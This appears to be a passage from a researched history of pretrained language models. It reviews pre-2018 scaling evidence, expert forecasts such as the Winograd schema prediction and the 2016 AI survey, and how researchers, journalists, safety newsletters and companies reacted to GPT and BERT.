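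This was strong evidence that language models would keep improving, but it could easily be read as discouraging. On ImageNet, ten times as many images would halve the share of wrong answers. Language models had the smallest exponents in the study, meaning that they improved the least with added data, and the researchers concluded that they would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate.

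They also did not test whether a lower loss helped with any other task. A forecaster could have tried to estimate the benefit from the name-finding results, where a fall in perplexity from 47.7 to 30.0 had raised the score by about 0.3 points. That is a 12% fall in loss, so Baidu's exponent suggests that the same 0.3-point gain would take about seven times as much text. The calculation is crude, since the two studies used different vocabularies and the lower perplexity had come from a larger network instead of more text.

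That evidence would have correctly suggested little improvement at finding names, where BERT later raised the record only slightly. But it would not have helped anyone predict BERT's gain at judging grammar, which was one of its largest. No published result connected a language model's loss to performance on tasks of that kind.

The formula had limits even for the loss. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that such studies showed that a power law existed but gave no way to predict a particular model's error. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) examined model size, data and computing power together for the transformer.

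### Why did nobody combine the pieces sooner?

The cost of computation is the obvious explanation, and for the early years it is a good one. Ruder wrote that word2vec caught on in 2013 partly because hardware was slow and few tools supported deeper networks. By 2016 the explanation is weaker, at least for large companies:

| Language model | Year | Training | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model with a perplexity of 30.0, later used for finding names | 2016 | 3 weeks on 32 processors | 672 |
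| OpenAI's model of product reviews | 2017 | 1 month on 4 processors | 120 |
| GPT | 2018 | 1 month on 8 processors | 240 |

Two years before GPT, Google had spent more processor time on a language model than OpenAI would spend on GPT, and had released the model for anyone to use. The comparison is rough because the processors differed. Cost probably discouraged smaller groups. OpenAI noted that many earlier projects had trained fairly small models on a single processor. Cost also limited how many variants anyone could try.

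A shortage of text explains very little of the delay. ULMFiT was trained on less than a sixth as much Wikipedia text as Collobert and Weston had used ten years earlier. GPT was trained on about 5 gigabytes of books, while OpenAI's 2017 model had used 38 gigabytes of product reviews. The belief that the training text had to resemble the task may have held researchers back. Dai and Le trained on film reviews to classify film reviews, and OpenAI chose product reviews because it wanted to measure sentiment.

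Trouble with fine-tuning is a better explanation. Fine-tuning had made results worse on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. All three of the 2017 systems described here avoided the problem by freezing the pretrained network, but this limited what the network could contribute. Radford and colleagues expected a simple classifier on frozen features to stop improving as labelled data grew, and to fall behind networks trained for the task. ULMFiT later made fine-tuning work with an LSTM, an architecture that had been available all along.

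Fine-tuning had worked well on IMDB in 2015, though, and Mou and colleagues found that even a high learning rate did not destroy what a network had learned, at least when the two tasks were similar. So the difficulty of fine-tuning does not fully explain why so few people followed up the 2015 result.

How research was organised probably explains much of the rest. Researchers competed on separate tasks, using specialised networks for each, and a new source of features was easiest to publish as an addition to one of these networks. Ruder wrote in The Gradient that after 2015 it "remained unclear whether a single pretrained language model was useful for many tasks". Finding out required running one model on many different tasks, and GLUE, the benchmark that made this routine, appeared only in April 2018. This explanation is hard to test, but it is consistent with the 2015 paper covering only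 classification and the 2017 paper on language-model features covering only tagging.

### What was foreseeable

A careful reader at the end of 2017 could have predicted that features from language models would improve many language systems. Researchers had published gains on several tasks, and the gains were larger when labels were scarce or the language model was better. The Baidu study was also a reason to expect better language models. ELMo was therefore foreseeable, and people who read conference submissions could already have seen it.

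It was much less clear that language modelling would beat the alternatives. Pretraining on translation had a wider set of results, the autoencoder had done better in two of the direct comparisons in 2015, and other groups were pretraining on natural language inference. Language modelling was a reasonable favourite because unlabelled text was so plentiful, but giving it even odds against all the other methods combined would have been defensible.

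Hardly any evidence suggested that one fine-tuned model would match or beat specialised models on most tasks within a year. The closest experiments had found that transfer failed between unlike tasks and that language-model features needed a specialised network on top. A 2008 model had already used the words on both sides of a given word, as BERT later did, but within an eleven-word window. In 2017, adding a backward language model improved name recognition by only about a quarter of a point. The largest jumps came on SWAG and the grammar test, and nobody could have forecast those scores because neither test existed before 2018.

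Hindsight makes the path look clearer than it was, partly because of how people now find the precursors. OpenAI named the 2015 paper and the sentiment neuron as the origins of GPT, so anyone who starts from GPT will come across them, but few people start from skip-thought vectors. In 2016, Mou and colleagues cited the 2008 paper as an example of transfer that did not work. In 2018, it won a "test of time" award at a leading machine-learning conference, according to *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2018), a blog post named after the paper.

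## What had experts forecast before 2018, and how did it turn out?

Written forecasts from before 2018 are free of hindsight, but most were too vague to score. The most specific one about language AI came from an expert on a conference panel, who predicted how poorly machines would still perform on a certain test two years later. The forecast was correct at its deadline but would have been wrong if the deadline had been a year later. Respondents to a 2016 survey also predicted when machines would manage several language tasks, and machines managed most of them somewhat earlier than predicted.

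### The Winograd forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI and co-founded the research institute MIRI, recalled a panel discussion in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Most of the well-known researchers on the panel agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, was very far off. From the audience, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years.

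After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, on which a recent result was between 50 and 60%, and felt "quite confident" that no technique would reach 80 or 90% in that time.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes the standard example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right half the time, the same as guessing. In most studies, people get more than 90% right.

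The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He and his colleagues thought a program would need common sense to do well, in this case knowledge about containers and sizes. They also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" would not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

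The only contest took place in 2016, with six programs and 60 questions. Kocijan and colleagues give the best score as 58%, while Quartz's *Easy questions that computers are terrible at answering* reported that no program got more than half right. Even 58% would be weak evidence of ability, because a program guessing at random would score at least that high about one time in eight.

Yudkowsky did not name the conference, but Beneficial AI 2017, held in California that January, fits his account. He attended it, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, whose presence he mentions. The schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a panel on human-level AI on 7 January with Hassabis, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and five others. That would put the deadline at 7 January 2019. This date roughly agrees with Yudkowsky's essay, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* announced and which said the forecast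 had a year left to run.

Most of the later scores are for a standard set of 273 sentences.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry | 60 pronoun questions | 58% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | Standard set | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | Standard set | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, without fine-tuning | Standard set | 70.7% |
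| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on similar sentences | Standard set | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | WNLI, the version in GLUE | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on many more such sentences | Standard set | 90.1% |

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (June 2018), Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the version their language models rated more probable. They concluded that the system had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". In October, a reply titled *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* argued that methods based on data could not be serious models of the reasoning that pronouns require. A method based on data scored 90.1% thirteen months later.

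The panellist's forecast therefore held, by about 16 points. It would have failed on WNLI's sentences if the deadline had been five months later, and on the standard set if it had been ten months later. The forecast was right whenever the panel was held, as long as it was before June 2017.

Extrapolation would not have predicted the final jump. The record score on the standard set rose by seven points in the eight months to February 2019, and at that rate would have reached about 79% in November.

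The forecast was safer in 2017 than Yudkowsky believed. He thought in October that the forecaster might already be nervous, because scores of up to 70% had appeared in a paper written soon after the panel. Those scores can't have been for the whole standard set, because Kocijan and colleagues identify the rule-based system of 2018, with 57.1%, as the first to beat chance on all 273 sentences. Scores on selected sentences were unreliable, and one system that got 69% on its developers' selection did no better than chance on a different selection.

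Anthony (2018) posted a similar question, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, on the forecasting site Metaculus in June 2018. The site shows a community forecast of 88.7%, but the question stayed open until May 2020, so this figure may reflect the results of 2019 more than foresight. The question resolved as "ambiguous" because nobody held another contest.

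### People who expected the test to fall

Some researchers had doubted the test from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who was assembling the sentences, that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to pass it without making progress on understanding. That April the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his colleagues reached 72.5%.

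Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and another of the test's designers, concede that these critics were right. They report that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved from simple word patterns, and that models that chose the right answer often could not identify the correct explanation for it. But neither Hofstadter nor Hovy gave a date, so their forecasts would have counted as correct no matter when machines passed the test. The panellist's forecast was about scores achieved by any technique, so it could have turned out wrong whether or not the machines understood anything.

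### The survey of 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, asking when AI would reach various milestones. The survey went out in May and June 2016, and 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted. Each of 32 specific milestones went to a random group of at least 24 people. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the date at which the average reached 50% as the median forecast.

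The table gives these dates for some of the language milestones. Nobody ran most of the tests exactly as the survey described them, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Roughly when AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2023 | 2023–2025 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a description and examples | 2024 | 2021 |
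| Translate as well as a bilingual person without training in translation | 2024 | By early 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | 2022–2023 |
| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | Not yet due |

The date for Python is the year OpenAI released Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code. Most of the other dates are based on the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The date for factual questions is the hardest to determine, because these models answered fluently but often made things up until developers connected them to web search.

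Such judgements are open to dispute. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* counted translation as achieved after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. But it judged that AI wasn't close on transcribing speech, because it assumed that AI had to match the best human transcribers. The survey asked only for the level of a typical human, in noise and with varied accents.

On this evidence, the researchers did fairly well. Their forecasts were up to about three years too late on tasks they had placed eight to ten years away. Even if forecasters are well calibrated, about half of all events should arrive before their 50% dates. The early arrivals are also weaker evidence of error than they seem, because they are not independent. The survey listed essays, translation and open questions as separate problems, but the same few models handled all of them. A forecaster who underestimated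 pretrained language models would therefore have predicted too late a date for every task.

The survey's main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, a year after BERT, in which newly contacted researchers held views similar to those of 2016. When AI Impacts, where Grace works, repeated its own survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT.

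The scores of 2018 and 2019 thus seem to have had little effect on what researchers as a group expected in the long run. That may have been reasonable, since better reading of short passages is weak evidence of when machines will do every job. But the same group then moved its forecast of that date by 13 years in one year, in response to systems built on the same method.

### How the wording changed the answers

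Some of the people surveyed in 2016 were asked about occupations instead of tasks: when would all occupations be "fully automatable", meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people? Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so the forecast for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. Yet the combined forecast for a 50% chance was 122 years for occupations, compared with 45 years for tasks.

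Yudkowsky took this as a sign that respondents had no real estimate and gave the answer that seemed socially desirable. A reader of his essay offered another explanation. People given the occupations version first had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated, and then when a job they expected to be automated especially late would be. If they put that job far in the future, they had to put "all occupations" even later to be consistent. Another commenter confirmed that the questions came in this order. If either explanation is right, few respondents can have had a settled date in mind before taking the survey.

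A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance within 10, 25 and 50 years. Both sets of answers describe the same probability curve. In their statistical model, people asked for years gave waiting times about 29% shorter, so a 50-year wait under the second wording would be about 36 years under the first. Grace and colleagues knew of no good reason to prefer either wording and averaged the two.

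Answers differed even more by where respondents had studied. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts did not predict respondents' answers. The 2016 date is therefore an average over large disagreements, and a shift of a few years between surveys could come from a change in who answered.

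### Other dated statements

In a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2014, Geoffrey Hinton said that the most exciting areas of the next five years would be understanding text and video. He said he would be disappointed if by then no system could watch a YouTube video and tell the story of what happened. He was right that text would be an exciting area, and BERT arrived within the five years. In late 2019, when the five years ended, systems could caption short clips but could not reliably retell a longer video.

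Christopher Manning was more cautious. In a 2015 article in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, he compared deep learning to a tsunami that had reached his field's conferences. But he noted that it had not reduced errors in higher-level language tasks as sharply as in speech and vision, and suggested that such large gains might be possible only in tasks that deal with raw signals. Three years later, GPT and then BERT cut the error rate on MNLI from 19.4% to 13.3%. This combined reduction of 31% was nearly as large as AlexNet's 37% on ImageNet. Manning had described the state of the field in 2015 accurately, and had suggested the limit to raw signals only as a possibility.

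On 4 October 2017, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, lectured on whether AI is good or evil (Stevens Institute of Technology, *Dr. Oren Etzioni*, 2017). According to the transcript Stevens published, he described machine learning as a last step that follows "copious manual labor by people", who label the data. Over the next five or ten years, he said, "we're going to see more and more of this". Twenty-three days later, the ELMo paper, largely the work of his own institute, appeared on a reviewing site. Systems like ELMo still needed labelled examples for each task, and their use did spread, so his forecast wasn't false. But it left out the change that was about to matter most, pretraining on unlabelled text.

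The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his forecasts easier to score by dating them. On 1 January 2018 he published a list, in *Predictions Scorecard*, that gave each entry a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date or both, or the label "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. He expected AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning to be generally acknowledged between 2023 and 2027, and thought that papers about it already existed. He later counted ChatGPT as fulfilling this forecast. The part about existing papers was perceptive, since *Attention Is All You Need* was then six months old. But ChatGPT is a product of deep learning, and researchers had acknowledged pretrained transformers as the next big thing by 2019.

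Other forecasts are still open. HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, put strong general AI at least 20 to 40 years away because nobody knew how to give a machine common sense. That range begins in 2035.

### Does a breakthrough look distant until it arrives?

Yudkowsky used the panel story to argue that when experts say something is fifty years away, they are often reporting that they don't see how to do it. They would feel the same way if the advance were two years away, so the feeling is little guide to the date. He gave three examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Ernest Rutherford called energy from the atom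 "moonshine" in 1933.

The feeling misleads for two further reasons. First, the date of an advance depends on the people who know the most about the problem, while most forecasters have only average knowledge of it. Second, researchers judge difficulty by their present tools, but Yudkowsky estimated that in machine learning one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. Etzioni's lecture fits the second reason better than the first, because the people with the new method worked for him.

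Gwern Branwen gives another reason in *Technology Forecasting*: pessimists tend to pick one route to a result and show that it won't work, when only one of the possible routes has to. With ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success in two years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Most contestants in 2016 tried to solve Winograd schemas with hand-built knowledge, which never worked well. Pretrained language models, which later did, barely existed at the time.

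The most detailed criticism concerns the historical cases. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, pointed out that the only source for Wright's remark is a speech he gave in 1908, when he was already famous for proving it wrong. He may have embellished it, or said it in 1901 out of frustration. Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard into looking for a way to release it, so the forecast contributed to its own failure. Fermi had spoken of a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single case can't show that his estimate was wrong, and nobody has collected his other forecasts to check how accurate they were.

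Aird's more important objection was that Yudkowsky and others had picked these cases because they were failures. Someone who searches the history of technology for experts who were badly wrong will find four examples whether experts are wrong 1% of the time or 99%. The cases show that confident experts can be wrong, but they hardly help us estimate how often.

Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One replied that when a forecast provokes its own refutation, technology becomes less predictable, which was Yudkowsky's point. Another argued that if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, the public cannot learn from them whether an advance is near. The second argument is a good answer about Fermi, and Yudkowsky had reported the 90% figure himself anyway. But it doesn't make the sample more representative.

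Another objection is that the feeling does stay the same, but that this is not a mistake. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, whatever has happened before. The expected wait is then 1 / 0.05, or 20 years, and it is still 20 years on the day before the breakthrough. A forecaster is therefore right to say "about 20 years" every time, but should also say that the chance of a breakthrough within two years is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. The mistake is to treat a long average wait as a guarantee that nothing will happen soon.

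Yudkowsky also read too much into the panel's silence. He thought that people who can say what will be impossible in ten years should have easier two-year predictions ready. But finding the *least* impressive thing that will still be impossible in two years requires comparing many candidates, and a wrong answer in front of one's peers is embarrassing. Long-range forecasts also don't always depend on short-range ones. Climate scientists, for example, can project warming without knowing next month's weather. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky himself had made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career.

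The Winograd forecast is better evidence than the stories about Wright and Fermi, because Yudkowsky published it before anyone knew the result. It partly counts against him, since an expert who had to choose one safe claim about the next two years chose correctly. But the 58% score in 2016 did not indicate that the claim would be wrong within three years, and even when machines passed the test, not everyone treated it as a signal. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises an early 2020 piece in which Etzioni proposed warning signs that AGI was near. Winograd schemas were among his examples, although RoBERTa had scored 90.1% on them a few months earlier.

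## How was the change received at the time?

Language researchers recognised BERT as important within two weeks of its release, and the New York Times reported on it within six weeks. A weekly AI safety newsletter listed it by title, without comment. Microsoft's chief technology officer grew alarmed after his company took about six months to reproduce it. All these people left dated records of their reactions, but most other accounts come from interviews in late 2022 or later, when the method's importance was widely known.

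### Language researchers in 2018 and 2019

In the June 2018 issue of his newsletter on language research, *Transfer learning, Chris Olah, Software 2.0, NMT with attention notebook* (Ruder, 2018), Ruder wrote that transfer learning was "getting hotter". ELMo had just won a best-paper award at a leading language conference, and a paper on transfer learning had won one at a vision conference. Journalists had begun to cover individual methods, and he asked, "is this too much hype?"

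He recommended three papers in that issue, including the new GPT paper. He described GPT as similar to ELMo and ULMFiT but with a more expressive network, and called its zero-shot ability "a cool aspect". GPT was not among his highlights of the fortnight, which included a talk on software and a guide to gradient boosting, an older machine-learning method.

A few weeks later Ruder published his essay on the ImageNet moment. He gave it one line in his newsletter issue *RL and teamwork, tracking the state of AI, Facebook and fake news*, telling readers interested in the future of the field that he had written "a perspective". After a conference that summer, he wrote in *ACL 2018 Highlights* that language models "seem to be a key driver of progress", and cited his own ULMFiT paper as evidence.

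Ruder first reacted to BERT in October, in *TensorFlow 2.0, PyToch Dev Conference, DecaNLP, BERT, Annotated Encoder-Decoder, ICLR 2019 reading*, where he called it "probably the hottest encoder at the moment". An encoder is a network that turns text into numbers for other programs to use. He praised the model as "well-executed" and attributed its gains to a deeper network that used the text on both sides of a word. He concluded that language model pretraining, a method he already believed in, had not yet reached its ceiling.

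He also called BERT's score on SWAG superhuman, although it was slightly below the majority vote of five workers.

Ruder had co-written ULMFiT, so he had reason to welcome any success of the approach, but others agreed with him about BERT. On 23 October, twelve days after BERT's release, Etymo's *5th October* (2018), a newsletter that tracked new AI papers, put it first in its list of trending papers and called it a "milestone paper".

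Later that year, in *ML on code, understanding RNNs, deep latent variable models*, Ruder welcomed language models trained on many languages at once, including BERT. The English benchmarks did not measure this aspect of BERT. He was confident that these models, together with new translation methods, would open the field to languages with little data, a hope he had expressed in his essay.

By summer 2019, many researchers had stopped analysing kinds of network in general and were studying how BERT in particular worked. They had found, for example, that they could remove many of its attention components with only a small loss in performance. Ruder reported that BERT had won the best-paper award at the conference that had honoured ELMo a year before. In the same issue of his newsletter, he wrote "The king is dead" to introduce XLNet, which had beaten BERT on 20 tasks about eight months after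 BERT's release.

### What researchers remembered later

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language researchers for an oral history in April 2025. One of them, Thomas McCoy, who had led the work on the HANS test, recalled members of his research team asking in summer 2017 whether they should look into transformers, and everyone concluding that transformers were "clearly just a flash in the pan". They were judging a new design for translation, more than a year before BERT, so his account doesn't show how anyone received pretrained language models.

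Others remembered similar doubts about the transformer. Ellie Pavlick, of Brown University, described a workshop at which Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its designers, stressed that its design owed little to knowledge of language. She said the main reaction was "This is all just hacks." Ray Mooney, a professor at the University of Texas, found the transformer paper interesting but saw no immediate breakthrough. But Nazneen Rajani, then his student, recalled that she and others in their reading group had thought the paper looked like a turning point.

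After almost eight years, people can easily embellish their memories of how they reacted, whether to make their doubt amusing or their belief flattering. Research from the time gives some support to those who remember doubting, since ELMo and ULMFiT still used the older LSTM after the transformer had appeared.

The researchers in the oral history remembered BERT attracting attention when it came out. Anna Rogers, then a young postdoctoral researcher, recalled her group deciding they would have to work on it "because that's what's trending". Julian Michael, who later wrote the reply to the octopus argument, said that many projects were "dropped on the floor" when BERT came out. Ruder's 2019 newsletter supports their recollections, describing the same crowding around one model as it happened. Sam Bowman, who often checked the results submitted to a benchmark leaderboard, noticed that more and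 more of them came from old or simple ideas at a larger scale, which changed what he expected next.

Even so, the greater shock in these memories was GPT-3 in 2020. The magazine's editors put BERT in a prologue and wrote that for many researchers everything changed with GPT-3. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on the topics of his recent doctoral students and thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Michael called BERT "a phase transition in the field" but GPT-3 "something more visceral", because people react more strongly to a system that produces language. BERT's results were mostly labels and scores, which impressed specialists but gave everyone else little to see.

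Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, gathered recollections more systematically. Between November 2022 and May 2023 they interviewed 26 language researchers for about an hour each. They chose people who varied in career stage, location and speciality, and asked them to recommend others. About two-thirds worked in universities. A team member who had not been present sorted each interview into themes, to limit the influence of any one interviewer. The method still has weaknesses, because people tend to recommend people they know, and because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released during the interview period and often served as points of comparison.

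The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After a key paper, many researchers apply the new method to one task after another. When the easy gains run out, others study its flaws, and eventually someone finds the next method. One interviewee who had worked in computer vision compared the rise of BERT with the period after AlexNet, when "it felt like every other paper" reported fine-tuning an ImageNet network on some new dataset.

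The comparison with ImageNet therefore also fits well as a description of how researchers behaved, regardless of the size of the jump or why the features transferred. The same interviewee said the work soon became dull because anyone who fine-tuned BERT for a new task would probably get high accuracy, and "That's the end." Most interviewees gave such work low status, though they granted that it showed where a method was useful and where it failed. Some worried that too many people now gather around one approach while, as one put it, "everything else gets abandoned".

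### The press

General readers first heard of the change before BERT existed. In September 2018, ArtsJournal's *Have Researchers Taught AI How To Recognize And Understand Language* carried the same press article as NewsLab. Its writer explained that reusable models had transformed computer vision but had "proved elusive" in language until the recent work.

The best-documented press reaction to BERT is Cade Metz's New York Times article of 19 November 2018, which Pulse reprinted under licence as *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*. Metz opened with BERT's rapid success on SWAG, the most dramatic of its eleven results. Like the test's creators, he left GPT's score out of the comparison. He added that BERT "was not even designed to take the test". That is true of its pretraining, but Google's researchers had fine-tuned it on SWAG questions before testing it.

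Metz then asked several researchers what the results meant. Jeremy Howard, who had built ULMFiT with Ruder, said that each time a system comes close to human level at something, people can "automate or augment human labor", and he named the work of lawyers, paralegals and doctors. He also warned that the same technology could make fake accounts on social media more convincing. Outside researchers had already used GPT in a system that was leading a contest to build the best chatbot.

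Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, doubted that progress would stay fast. He argued that researchers work on the tasks where they can make progress and avoid the rest. If so, the record scores of 2018 came from a biased sample of the skills that language requires. He said the systems were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose".

Oren Etzioni agreed with Marcus that machines remained far from human common sense, even though his institute had created the test that BERT had just done so well on. But he spoke of "explosive progress" and believed that the course of language research had changed. In his lecture thirteen months earlier, he had expected ever more labelling by hand, but he was now describing a field in which the biggest gains came from unlabelled text.

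None of the three disputed the test scores. Howard focused on what people could do with the existing systems, and Marcus on what the tests left out. Etzioni thought the field was advancing explosively but was still far from its goal. Sam Bowman, who had helped to build GLUE, similarly called the technology a step towards "still-faraway goals", such as summarising large collections of information to help people make decisions.

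Metz also reported that Ruder saw BERT as a "wake-up call", because he and other researchers had assumed that language technology had hit a ceiling. This is hard to reconcile with Ruder's essay, in which he announced a new era three months before BERT. In his October newsletter he made the narrower point that one method had not reached its ceiling. Metz may have broadened the remark when he paraphrased it, or Ruder may have been describing the field's view rather than his own.

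In one surviving reader response, *Artificial Intelligence and a Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence!*, Picciano (2018) posted the whole article that morning on his City University of New York blog and commented, "Another small but important step for A.I.!"

### People working on AI safety

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, began the weekly *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018. It covers recent work relevant to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend (Shah, 2018). Shah and a few contributors summarise the items they find most relevant, often adding an opinion, and list the rest by title. For each of four issues, the table shows what the issue contained on pretrained language models and another item that got a full summary.

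| Issue | Pretrained language models | Another item, with a full summary |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (18 June 2018) | GPT, title only | An agent that learns to follow instructions in a small grid of coloured shapes |
| 13 (2 July 2018) | None | OpenAI Five, a team of networks that plays the video game Dota 2 |
| 28 (15 October 2018) | BERT, title only | A system that learns by trial and error to rephrase questions |
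| February 2019 | GPT-2, first item, with summary and opinion | A paper on how AI could change people's incentives |

The agent in issue 11 took instructions in a simple artificial language and could, for example, find a red square south of a blue circle. Shah gave more space to this agent than to GPT, which had set records on a range of tests in English. But the agent's training was directly relevant to alignment, because it had to learn from examples what people wanted.

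Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #28*, put BERT under "Miscellaneous (AI)". He wrote at length about a question-rephrasing system that used reinforcement learning. Nearly all of its rephrased questions began with "what is name", and many repeated their key terms. Shah took this as a sign that the underlying question-answering program was matching repeated words instead of using the question's meaning. He was therefore paying attention to language systems and their faults, but he came to them through reinforcement learning.

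His comments on OpenAI Five help to explain why. In *Alignment Newsletter #13*, published in July, Shah (2018) was surprised that a simple existing method, given enormous computing power, could learn long-term strategy. The networks had learned by playing against themselves, and Shah considered whether learning from the plentiful records of human games would be better, but he thought that a dependence on human data was "unlikely to get us to general intelligence". He was writing about games, but GPT, which had come out three weeks earlier, depended entirely on human data, in the form of books.

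In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a larger version of GPT trained on far more text. Shah put it at the top of that week's Alignment Newsletter. He was surprised that about ten times as much data and a model about ten times as large had been enough for such results. He thought they gave "a lot of support" to the idea that training on diverse unlabelled text, with enough computation, can lead to generally capable AI. Seven months earlier he had doubted that human data could lead there, but GPT-2 made him think it might.

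These newsletter issues are weak evidence of how AI safety researchers in general reacted. Shah chose items for their relevance to alignment, and a new record on a reading test has no obvious bearing on it. The issue with BERT appeared four days after the paper, which left little time to study it. GPT-2 also raised a question that safety researchers could hardly avoid, because OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse and people argued about the decision for days. One of GPT-2's creators, Dario Amodei, was already known for his work on AI safety, so at least some people in the field were much closer to language models than a newsletter could show.

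Jack Clark's weekly newsletter *Import AI* is a useful comparison because it covered AI and policy in general. Clark worked at OpenAI and so had good reason to promote GPT, but he gave it only two sentences in *Import AI #99* in June 2018, in a section of company news near the end. He found it interesting that a system could get what were then high scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to, after learning only from large amounts of data.

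Clark's interest seems to have grown over the following year. He led *Import AI 120* with the news that the Winograd test was "not as hard as we thought". By spring 2019 he was following the GLUE record closely enough to report a rise from 83.1 to 83.2, and he noted that the new leader, a Stanford system, used BERT.

### Companies

At least one Google employee saw BERT, which Google had made, as a threat to the company. Willison (2024), in *11th February 2024*, quotes a 2018 internal email by Eric Lehman, who worked on search. Lehman's "startling conclusion from BERT" was that learning from raw text could largely replace huge amounts of user feedback. Google had more of that feedback than any rival because so many people used its search engine. If raw text could replace it, another company might match Google's results without having as many users.

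Lehman saw a precedent in machine translation. Neural networks had recently "reset the translation game", as he put it, and wiped out much of the advantage companies had built up with older methods. Google did well after the change, but a small startup still beat Google's new translator on benchmarks.

On 12 June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), later became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI and Google's laboratories competed to produce the most impressive "game-playing stunt". He changed his mind when they used their existing infrastructure to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He grew more worried as he looked into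 the gap between Microsoft and these competitors.

His main example was the larger version of BERT. Microsoft had what Scott called the template for the model, but took about six months to train it because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google's training run took four days, so most of Microsoft's six months must have gone into building the ability to train such a model. Scott reckoned that Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, which gave it a year's head start in putting the model into products and moving on to larger ones.

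He thought he could see the results in Google's products. Google Search had just gained ten percentage points on one of the question-answering measures that Microsoft tracked, which he attributed to models like BERT. Gmail's sentence completions were getting "scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in machine learning at large scale.

Microsoft looked strong on the public benchmarks at the time because MT-DNN had set a record on GLUE. But its researchers had started from BERT, which Google had already trained, and even Microsoft lacked the skills and equipment to train such a model from scratch. This gap, which the benchmark rankings did not show, alarmed Scott.

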